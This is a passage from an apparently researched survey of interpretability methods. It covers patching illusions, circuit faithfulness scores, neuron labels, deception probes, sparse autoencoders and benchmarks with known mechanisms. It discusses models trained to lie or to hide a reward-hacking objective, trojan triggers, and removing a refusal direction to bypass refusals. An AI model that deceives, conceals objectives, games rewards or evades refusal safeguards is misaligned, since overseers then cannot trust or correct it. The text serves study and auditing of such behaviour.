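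$$y = r + 2n_2 .$$

Take a base input with the answer −1, so that the activations are $(-1, 0)$, and a source input with the answer 1 and activations $(1, 0)$. Patching along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$a' = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), \qquad y = -1 + 2 = 1 .$$

The component plays no part in the network's normal work, yet the output flips exactly as it would if the component had been supplying the answer. This happens because the first neuron's value differs between the inputs, and the diagonal carries that difference to the second neuron, which can affect the output. An automatic search for the direction with the largest effect would choose this diagonal.

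Patching the whole component reveals the mistake. The activations become $(1, 0)$ and the output stays at −1. If the component carried the answer to the output, patching part of it should not have an effect that patching all of it lacks. Another warning sign is that the partial patch sets $n_2$ to 1, although $n_2$ is zero on every real input.

Makelov and colleagues ask for further evidence that the model uses the chosen direction, but they don't reject this kind of patching. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who use a search of this kind called distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

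They also argue that explanations from their method can still predict and control what a model does. This is a good defence if the aim is control. In the small network above, the diagonal patch can flip the answer, but anyone using it to find where the answer normally comes from would look in the wrong place. The small network doesn't settle the separate objection about the definition. The two sides may be closer than the titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

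### Thousands of explanations with perfect scores

An explanation can also pass every test researchers normally use even though many incompatible explanations pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

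They first listed every circuit in this network, ran each one alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. They found 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
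- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, and scored each match using interchange interventions. For example, on the input (1, 1), the first algorithm computes "A or B" as 1 and "not (A and B)" as 0, so its answer is 0. Replacing the second value with its value on the input (0, 1), which is 1, changes the answer to 1. If the neurons match, replacing their activations with those from (0, 1) should also change the network's answer to 1. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all.

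As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The first approach's figures are underestimates because the search left out the densest circuits. No network had only one explanation under the first approach. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't reliably leave only one.

Such large counts need care because two circuits that differ by one connection count as two explanations, even if the connection does almost nothing. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so it provides few hard cases. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model's behaviour is far more varied, which might rule out more explanations, but it also has far more parts,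 which might allow more. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The problem gets worse if researchers can match algorithms to activations in any way they like. Most studies allow only linear matches, in which a variable corresponds to a direction in activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the matches can be arbitrarily complex.

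The match is like a lookup table. If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough table can identify the input from its activations and list the value the algorithm would have computed. To pass interchange tests, the table must also list, for every change in that value, activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The match can pass only if such activations exist, but it can then do so because the table contains the algorithm, even if the network doesn't. The proof therefore shows that the meaning of a linear match depends on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly, not that such matches are meaningless. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a match to allow once researchers drop that assumption. Probes that can memorise random labels raise the same difficulty.

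Even agreement between two circuits can come from the researcher's choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared a normal model with one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. The ten top-scoring attention heads in each model overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties in score, but far less when ties were broken at random. If many heads tie and the rule always takes the same ones first, two models will seem to share a circuit even if they don't.

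### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Having many candidates would matter less if the usual score could at least pick out the better ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. They gave each circuit $S$ two scores. The faithfulness score $F(S)$ is the negative of the KL divergence between the model's outputs and the circuit's on 100 prompts, so higher is better. The behaviour score $Q(S)$ is, for most tasks, the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, mistakes included. For the greater-than task, it is the share of answers that name a later year. A misranking occurs when

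$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B),$$

where $B$ is the circuit with better behaviour and $W$ the one with worse.

Geng and colleagues first made candidates by hand, swapping some of the connections or heads in published circuits for others. With resampling, the faithfulness score misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of candidate pairs, depending on the task. For greater-than, misranking rose from 4.4 per cent under resampling to 53.4 per cent under zero ablation. In those misranked pairs, the better-scoring circuit was actually worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when they compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions, with misranking rates of 3.9 and 33.9 per cent respectively.

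They then ran four automatic methods for finding circuits on the same four language-model tasks. The table shows how often the score misranked two circuits found by the same method. The last column gives the average difference in $Q$ for pairs misranked under resampling.

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Behaviour lost under resampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 |
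| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 |

Other measures of faithfulness misranked these pairs about as often. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0 per cent of them, compared with 16.4 per cent for scores based on the difference between logits and 17.6 per cent for scores based on the difference between probabilities.

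The last column makes the resampling figures less alarming. Each test prompt was run with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a gap of one point means three answers out of 300. Some pairs with gaps this small may not differ in quality, and their order in $Q$ could change with new prompts. Larger gaps are harder to dismiss, and among the hand-altered circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling involved a gap of at least five points.

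$Q$ is also an intervention test. It measures a circuit's answers after replacing everything outside the circuit with resampled values, so it favours resampling over the other two methods. The rise from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent shows that zero ablation and resampling rank greater-than circuits differently, but it doesn't by itself show that resampling is right. A circuit can also match the model's answers without using the same mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

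Ten small models with known mechanisms provide some independent support for $Q$, as their correct circuits scored between 97 and 100 per cent. On one of these models, zero ablation favoured the worse circuit in 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered version. The average gap was 61 points, so zero ablation was clearly misleading in this case. $Q$ is less convincing for the docstring task, where the published circuit scored only 34 per cent and several automatic methods did slightly better.

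Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's parts normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals can harm one circuit more than another. To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that the score had misranked, where $Q$ differed by at least half a point and the misranking also appeared on new prompts. They restored the model's own signals on some connections outside each circuit, looking for a restoration that made the score rank the better circuit first. They found one for 96 of the 100 pairs, and the corrections held on prompts they had not used in the search.

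The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so this doesn't mean that a typical restoration has a 96 per cent chance of working. A good control would be to count how often the same search reverses a correct ranking. Still, 60 pairs needed only about 5 per cent of the groups of incoming connections restored, typically 17 connections in one group. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong preference. It doesn't give researchers a better score, because a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not have computed. If a few outside connections can reverse a ranking, they may belong in the circuit.

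### Finding interventions that separate the survivors

When several explanations have passed the same tests, the researcher needs an intervention for which they predict different results. Such an intervention might change parts of the model that an explanation leaves out. An interchange test changes the neurons in an explanation but doesn't check that other neurons are irrelevant, so it is worth running each explanation's test on its rival's neurons.

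Suppose a network computes XOR by the first algorithm above, and neurons $p$ and $q$ are both active whenever "A or B" is true. In one explanation, the network uses $p$ for this step, and in another, it uses $q$. Both explanations make the same predictions on every ordinary input. The table shows what each predicts if a researcher replaces the activation of one or both neurons with its value on the input (0, 0), where "A or B" is false.

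| Input | Neuron replaced | Answer if the network uses $p$ | Answer if it uses $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | $p$ | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | $q$ | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Both | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | $p$ | 0 | 0 |

Only the first two rows distinguish between the explanations. In the last row, the answer is 0 whatever happens to "A or B", because A and B are both 1. The choice of input therefore matters as much as the choice of neuron. It also helps to try changes of several sizes, because a large change might saturate a later neuron and hide the difference. The most useful sizes are those for which the explanations predict clearly different outputs.

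The first two tests can also show that both explanations are wrong. If replacing either neuron alone changes the answer to 0, the network needs both. If neither replacement changes it, one neuron may be a backup for the other, or the network may use something else. Replacing both at once would distinguish these, because the answer should change to 0 if one neuron is a backup and stay at 1 if the network uses something else.

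## Do labels for neurons, features and probes survive near misses and new data?

The tests on $p$ and $q$ relied on knowing that both neurons are active whenever "A or B" is true. To learn what a neuron or feature in a language model responds to, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of texts, find the ones on which it is most active, and label it with what those texts have in common.

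The label was bound to fit these easy cases. They leave out the texts most likely to contradict it, such as those that have the named property but don't activate the feature, or that activate it moderately for a different reason.

### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

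Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, but in only 4 of 29 sets drawn at random. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

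Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they resemble one another. Each dataset covers a different region of the activation space and so supplies different neighbours. The annotators also contributed, since some were much quicker than others to see patterns.

Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each group. In each dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none.

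They advised testing a label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results are less exposed to the illusion because each set of prompts came from at least two sources. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses occur in only one kind of text.

### "French text"

Suppose that a researcher runs 10,000 sentences through a model, of which 200 are French, 200 are Spanish and the rest are English. The 20 sentences that most activate a feature are all French, so the researcher labels it "French text". The label fits 20 out of 20, but the feature might respond to something else:

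- all French sentences and, more weakly, all Spanish ones, which makes the label too narrow;
- only the 40 French sentences that come from recipes, which makes it too broad;
- those 40 and, more weakly, 60 sentences from Spanish recipes, which makes it wrong in both ways.

Precision and recall distinguish these possibilities. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a label as a prediction of when the feature will be active, which gives

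$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{French and active}}{\text{French}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{French and active}}{\text{active}} .$$

(The names swap if we treat the feature as a detector of French.) The table also includes overlap and accuracy. Overlap is the number of French sentences that activate the feature, divided by the number of sentences that are French, activate the feature, or both. Accuracy is the share of all sentences for which the label correctly predicts whether the feature is active.

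| What activates the feature | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French and Spanish text | 200/200 = 1.00 | 200/400 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 98.0% |
| French recipes | 40/200 = 0.20 | 40/40 = 1.00 | 0.20 | 98.4% |
| French and Spanish recipes | 40/200 = 0.20 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.15 | 97.8% |

Spanish sentences are near misses for the label "French", and a researcher has to look for them on purpose, because a random sample of 20 sentences would contain none about two-thirds of the time. English sentences don't help to choose between "French" and "French or Spanish", because the feature should be inactive on them under either label. To test whether "French" is too broad, the researcher needs French sentences chosen without regard to the feature's activation.

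### Which scores notice a bad label?

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores that researchers use, or could use, to evaluate labels. They started with neurons whose best label they knew and damaged the labels in two ways, each of which should lower a useful score. For the label "French text", the missing labels test would involve marking half of the French sentences as not French. The extra labels test would involve marking randomly chosen other sentences as French until the number marked French had doubled.

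The table shows how often some of the scores fell, averaged over neurons and probes from vision and language models. To pass, a score had to fall more than 90 per cent of the time in both tests, and also on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were extra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
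| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Correlation, half the sample from the most active inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the property ranks above one without it. Three other scores passed: cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision–recall curve.

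Checking whether a neuron's top inputs fit its label measures recall. Broadening a label can never lower its recall, so the label "text" would get a perfect score on any language feature. Most of the other failures occurred because many neurons are rarely active. Accuracy then depends mainly on the many inputs that lack the property and don't activate the neuron, which is why all three wrong labels above score about 98 per cent. Taking half of the sample from the most active inputs, as some well-known work on automatic labels did, makes correlation behave more like recall.

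A good score can't make up for a lack of hard cases. If the 10,000 sentences had included only two in Spanish, the overlap for the feature that responds to both languages would have been 200/202, or 0.99. Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as the minimum a scoring method should pass.

### Writing the missing cases

Researchers can also search for hard cases or have a language model write them. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that negative examples chosen for their similarity expose this better.

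Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features activate on new texts similar to their top examples. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten more of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In a large sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored high, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

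The texts might have failed to activate the features because the language model wrote poor imitations. To check this, people compared 62 of the failed texts with real examples of the feature each was meant to activate. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83 per cent for real examples themselves, so poor imitation doesn't seem to explain the failures. However, the sample left out features that were rare or that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These made up about four-fifths of the autoencoder's features, and the results may not apply to them.

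Sensitivity only tests whether a label is too broad. A feature labeled "French" that also responds to Spanish would get a perfect score, because it is active on every new French text. Oikarinen and colleagues raise the same objection to evaluations that use only generated examples of the property.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for both kinds of error. Researchers had often found "reasoning" features by comparing written-out reasoning with ordinary text. But written-out reasoning contains words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature might respond to those words alone.

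Ma and colleagues give a simple argument for why sparse autoencoders might favour such words. Suppose that "wait" adds 1 along a single direction in the activations, while the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 other directions with values of about 0.1 each. In their simplified model, the penalty shrinks each value $h_i$ to

$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(h_i)\,\max\left(|h_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right).$$

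With $\lambda = 0.4$, the value for "wait" falls to 0.8, but about 95 per cent of the other values become zero. Real autoencoders are more complicated, so this result is a reason to test the features rather than evidence against them.

One study took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the features. Those figures include weak effects, and each feature was rated on whichever way of inserting the words worked best, so some of the activations may be due to chance. The large effects are more convincing, and between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed one in the 14 combinations in the main results.

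Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. A language model guessed what each feature detected. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it should not. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

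This is good evidence against the claim that any of these features detects only reasoning. But the search had up to ten rounds to find three exceptions of each kind, so even a fairly good label might have failed. Running the same search on features whose labels nobody doubts would be a natural control. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their tests would miss.

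### False, or only unlikely?

A probe gets its name from its training data, so a "truth probe" may have learned something that merely accompanies truth in its training statements. Comparing it with probes trained on random labels or on networks with random weights can show whether its score depends on what the model learned, but not which property the probe learned.

Suppose a probe is trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". It could classify these correctly by detecting whether the two places usually appear together. Negated statements distinguish this from detecting truth, because adding "not" reverses whether a statement is true but leaves the two places the same.

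| Statement | A truth probe answers | A probe for familiar pairs answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True |
| Paris is in Spain | False | False |
| Paris is not in Spain | True | False |
| Paris is not in France | False | True |

If the probe is wrong on nearly all the negated statements, it probably detects familiar pairs. If it is right about half the time, neither explanation fits, and the probe may not work on negated sentences. A test on a new topic, such as chemistry, checks whether the probe learned something specific to cities. It doesn't distinguish detecting truth from detecting familiar pairs, because a statement like "Gold is a metal" is true and also contains a familiar pair.

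The probe might instead detect whether a text sounds false. Common misconceptions help test this because they sound true to many people. For example, a model may label as false the claim that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, even though the claim appears many times in its training data. The researcher should first ask the model about each misconception, because the test works only on those it labels false. Facts that the model gets wrong are also useful, since a probe for what the model treats as true should match the model's mistake.

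*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish contradictions, which are impossible as well as false, from coherent statements. It chose two candidate features for each type of statement and showed their activations on the same 85 prompts used to choose them. The paper calls the analysis exploratory and warns that a few surface patterns could produce the same result.

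### Different kinds of lie

A statement can be false without being a lie, so a deception probe needs further hard cases. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of conversations in which the model gives exactly the same answer. Only the instructions differ, and they determine whether the answer counts as honest or deceptive. The paper then tested the probes on two other datasets. The scores are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5.

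| Test data | What makes a reply deceptive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | The instructions | Three probes at 1.000, the lowest at 0.948 |
| AI Liar | The instructions | Four of five probes above 0.95, the best at 0.992 |
| Role-play | The content of the reply | The best at 0.706 |

AI Liar is new data, but it is an easy case for testing whether the probes detect deception or only an instruction to deceive, because both explanations predict a high score. In the role-play data, the reply itself has to reveal the deception, so a probe for instructions should do poorly. The low scores there support the instruction explanation but don't prove it, since the role-play conversations may also differ from the training data in other ways.

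Averages can hide this difference. Most of the probes did very well on one new dataset and much worse on the other. When the study pooled the two datasets, the best probe scored 0.722, which on its own would suggest weak performance in general.

The same study notes that an earlier probe from the research organisation Apollo scored 0.964 on the role-play data. That probe read a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the study suggests that size may explain the difference. Testing this would require training the same probe on the same data in models of several sizes.

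*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gives a reason to check the training data first when a probe fails. Kumar tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights. With standard training, the probes seemed to get worse as the models got larger. After he added training examples in varied styles, probes on the 4-billion and 27-billion models reached average AUCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. He concludes that the earlier failures came from narrow training data, not from a limit on what linear probes can detect.

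This is strong evidence that a probe can fail even when the model has the information. But a new style is a milder change than a new reason for calling a reply deceptive. A probe could learn to recognise lies the model was instructed to tell, in every style, and still miss a lie it told without instruction.

### When is a reply a lie?

To test a deception probe, researchers need replies they know are lies. Identifying lies is harder than labelling statements true or false, because whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model represents as true.

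*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, a dataset of replies labelled as honest or as lies. In the part used for training, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model is told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. The last condition is meant to exclude honest mistakes.

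When a model is told to deceive, a wrong answer may be a guess rather than a lie, even if the model answered correctly when asked to be truthful. Suppose a model knows whether 80 of 100 statements are true and guesses on the other 20. When asked to be truthful, it gets about 90 right. When told to deceive, it gives wrong answers to the 80 it knows and guesses again on the rest, getting about five of the ten it previously guessed correctly wrong. About 5 of the 85 replies labelled as lies would be guesses. Asking each question several times would catch many of these.

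The definition also leaves out replies that mislead without saying anything false. Role-play raises a different problem, because a model writing a dishonest character's lines in a story produces false statements that the user who asked for the story knows are fiction. If the dataset labels these lines as lies, a probe that doesn't flag them has failed, but it may be right about whether the model is deceiving anyone.

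The audit study tests its probes on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, but only Llama has data for all three. Gemma has data for one, and Mistral and Qwen have data for the other two. If probes did better on Gemma than on Qwen, the cause could be the model or the kind of lie.

### Features on shifted data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes built from sparse-autoencoder features usually did worse on altered data than probes built from raw activations. We might have expected the opposite, because the features are supposed to represent concepts. They trained both kinds of probe on ordinary examples from eight tasks, then tested them on altered ones. In some tasks they translated the text, and in others they changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

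The probes might have done worse on the new data because they relied on irrelevant features, or because the relevant features themselves failed there. To test the first explanation, Kantamneni and colleagues used a language model to rank eight features by relevance in each of three tasks, then removed the least relevant. In two tasks this raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost on the altered data.

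The second reason explained more. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the most relevant feature had the label "mentions of living rooms". Used alone, this feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on text translated into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. The label was too broad, just as "French text" would be too broad for a feature that responds only to French recipes.

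*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether features could be used to detect if a question is answerable. Ordinary probes did better than the features on the kind of data used for training or selection. The features gave inconsistent results on other kinds of data, but they did not always do badly.

A missing feature can also mislead researchers. In the refusal experiment reported in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and others trained one sparse autoencoder for the model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat on real chats and another on web text. They put both datasets into chat format, so the format did not cause the difference in results. Lee and colleagues, however, describe the experiment as a contrast between chat-formatted data and web text.

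A known direction in this model's activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones and helps control refusal. A single feature from the chat autoencoder reproduced this direction so well that it took more than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder to do better. Removing the chat feature's direction from the model also bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the known direction. The closest web-text feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb".

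The model represented refusal throughout, but someone who searched only the web-text autoencoder could have concluded that the model did not. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for an autoencoder of this size to learn a separate feature for them. They tested one small model and trained one autoencoder on each dataset, so the size of the effect may vary.

### Useful within a stated scope

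Defenders of these methods can reply that a label doesn't have to hold everywhere. The "living room" feature detects the English phrase very well, and relabelling it as a detector of that phrase would remove the failure on French. Similarly, the researchers in the refusal study had hoped to train one autoencoder and reuse it for every purpose, but they now recommend training on data from the relevant domain when a general one fails. Kantamneni and colleagues also present their results as one piece of evidence about the usefulness of sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of them.

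This reply is convincing if users can tell which inputs are within the scope. They can easily check whether a text is in English before relying on the "living room" feature, but they will find it much harder to know what kind of lie a model will tell before using a probe to catch it. A probe that works only on instructed lies could still help researchers study those lies in a laboratory, but if it detected no lies during ordinary use, that would be little evidence that the model is being honest.

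## What do models with known mechanisms show about a method?

If a deception probe detects nothing, either the model didn't lie or the probe missed its lies. Researchers can tell which only if they know from some other source whether the model lied, and with ordinary language models they usually don't. Some researchers therefore build models with a known mechanism, meaning a computation or behaviour they put there themselves. They can then run a method on the model and compare the method's explanation with the right one.

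When researchers set every weight in a model themselves, they know exactly how it works, but it will be unlike a trained model. Letting training choose the weights makes the model more realistic, but may not produce the mechanism they intended.

### Programs compiled into weights

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler of the same name that translates short programs into transformers, setting every weight. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose two kinds of instruction correspond to the two kinds of block in a transformer. One kind changes the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns it into a block of neurons. The other selects certain positions and averages their values, and Tracr turns it into an attention head.

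One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The table shows its two steps on the input "x a c x".

| Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons: is this token an "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head: average of the row above, up to this token | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and each step in the table has its own dimension. Suppose we used an interpretability method and concluded that the model counts the "x" tokens and then divides by the number of tokens. This explanation predicts every output correctly, but it is wrong because no part of the model stores a count. It would be much harder to be sure that a trained network doesn't store one.

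Compiled models may be too easy to interpret, because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals. Thurnherr and Riesen present this as evidence that the simple form of compiled weights is interpretable, so it is weak evidence about trained weights.

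Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They trained the compressed models to match the originals at every layer, not only in their final answers. A compressed model for sorting numbers reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8. The original had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described the compressed model exactly.

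### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, let training set the weights, but they train for the mechanism as well as the answers. Their collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assign each step of a program to a part of the new network, such as an attention head. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

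- Behaviour: the network gives the wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- Interchange: after an assigned part receives its activations from another input, the network's answer differs from the program's answer after the same swap.
- Strictness: after an unassigned part receives its activations from another input, the network's answer changes.

Gupta and colleagues added the strictness penalty to an existing method. To see why it matters, suppose a program computes $3x + 2$ and a network adds the outputs of three parts. Part A, the only assigned part, outputs $3x + 2$, B outputs $x$, and C outputs $-x$. For $x = 2$, the network's answer is $8 + 2 - 2 = 8$, which is correct. If A receives its value from $x = 5$, the answer is $17 + 2 - 2 = 17$, which matches the program's output for $x = 5$. The network passes both older tests even though B and C perform computations that aren't in the program.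 Giving B its value from $x = 5$ reveals this by changing the answer to $8 + 5 - 2 = 11$.

In networks trained without the strictness penalty, parts outside the circuit affected the output. In networks trained with it, these parts had little effect when Gupta and colleagues replaced their activations with averages or with activations from other inputs, but some affected the output when the replacement was zero. This could mean that the circuits are not entirely correct. However, the penalty allows a part outside the circuit to add the same amount on every input, and only replacing its activations with zero removes that amount.

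The networks resemble normally trained ones more than compiled models do. In one example, the weights were distributed similarly to those of a normally trained network. On 11 tasks, their accuracy after ablation also tracked that of normally trained networks more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did.

Testing on models with known circuits can reveal differences between methods that otherwise look equally good. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, while subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found little difference between the two. On 16 of the InterpBench models, ACDC was clearly better. A randomly drawn ACDC score would be higher than a randomly drawn subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time.

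Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, which they suggest could explain why subnetwork probing and EAP, another gradient method, did worse. The gradients may have been small because training continued until the models passed every swap test on the validation data. EAP-IG also uses gradients, but its scores did not differ significantly from ACDC's, so small gradients don't make every gradient method do worse. Small gradients are less of a concern for Geng and colleagues' study, which used small models with known mechanisms to show that zero ablation can favour the worse circuit, because ablation doesn't use gradients.

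### Finding a trojan

InterpBench tests whether a method can explain a behaviour the researcher already knows about. Another kind of benchmark tests whether a method can help someone discover a behaviour. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built such a test using trojans, which are behaviours trained into a network so that a specific trigger in the input causes an unexpected output. They put 12 trojans into an image classifier by adding altered or mislabelled images to its training data.

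| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Any image with a smiley emoji pasted in becomes a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Any image redrawn in the style of a jaguar's coat becomes a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Any photograph that happens to contain a fork becomes a "cicada" | 31–43% |

An ordinary set of test images reveals a trojan only if some of the images contain its trigger. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained the trigger, a patch, and checked whether each method's map highlighted it. Even with the trigger present, most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

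Nine other methods don't need images with the trigger, because they construct images that push the network towards the suspicious answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the constructed images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. No method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked reliably for style trojans. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods and did slightly better than any other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

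Real flaws would be harder to find than the trojans in this test, where the methods started from the network's wrong answer, the right trigger was always among the options, and there was always a trojan to find.

### A language model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, teams investigate a model without knowing what its developers trained into it. Marks and others ran one in 2025 with a language model that had a hidden objective. They had given the model 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, according to *Diff Mining* (2026). Two of these beliefs were that reward models prefer recipes that include chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Marks and others then trained the model to hide these beliefs.

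Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams discovered that a model's objective was reward hacking, which meant exploiting flaws in how reward models score outputs. This shows that people can sometimes uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. But four teams and one model are too few to show how reliably they can do so, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

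The model has remained useful for testing new methods, such as *Diff Mining*, which looks for a fine-tuning objective in the differences between logits. *Diff Mining* identified tokens for this model that included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". The paper highlights tokens that match the known beliefs, and someone who did not know those beliefs might have overlooked "chocolate" in a longer list.

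### The same behaviour, trained in four ways

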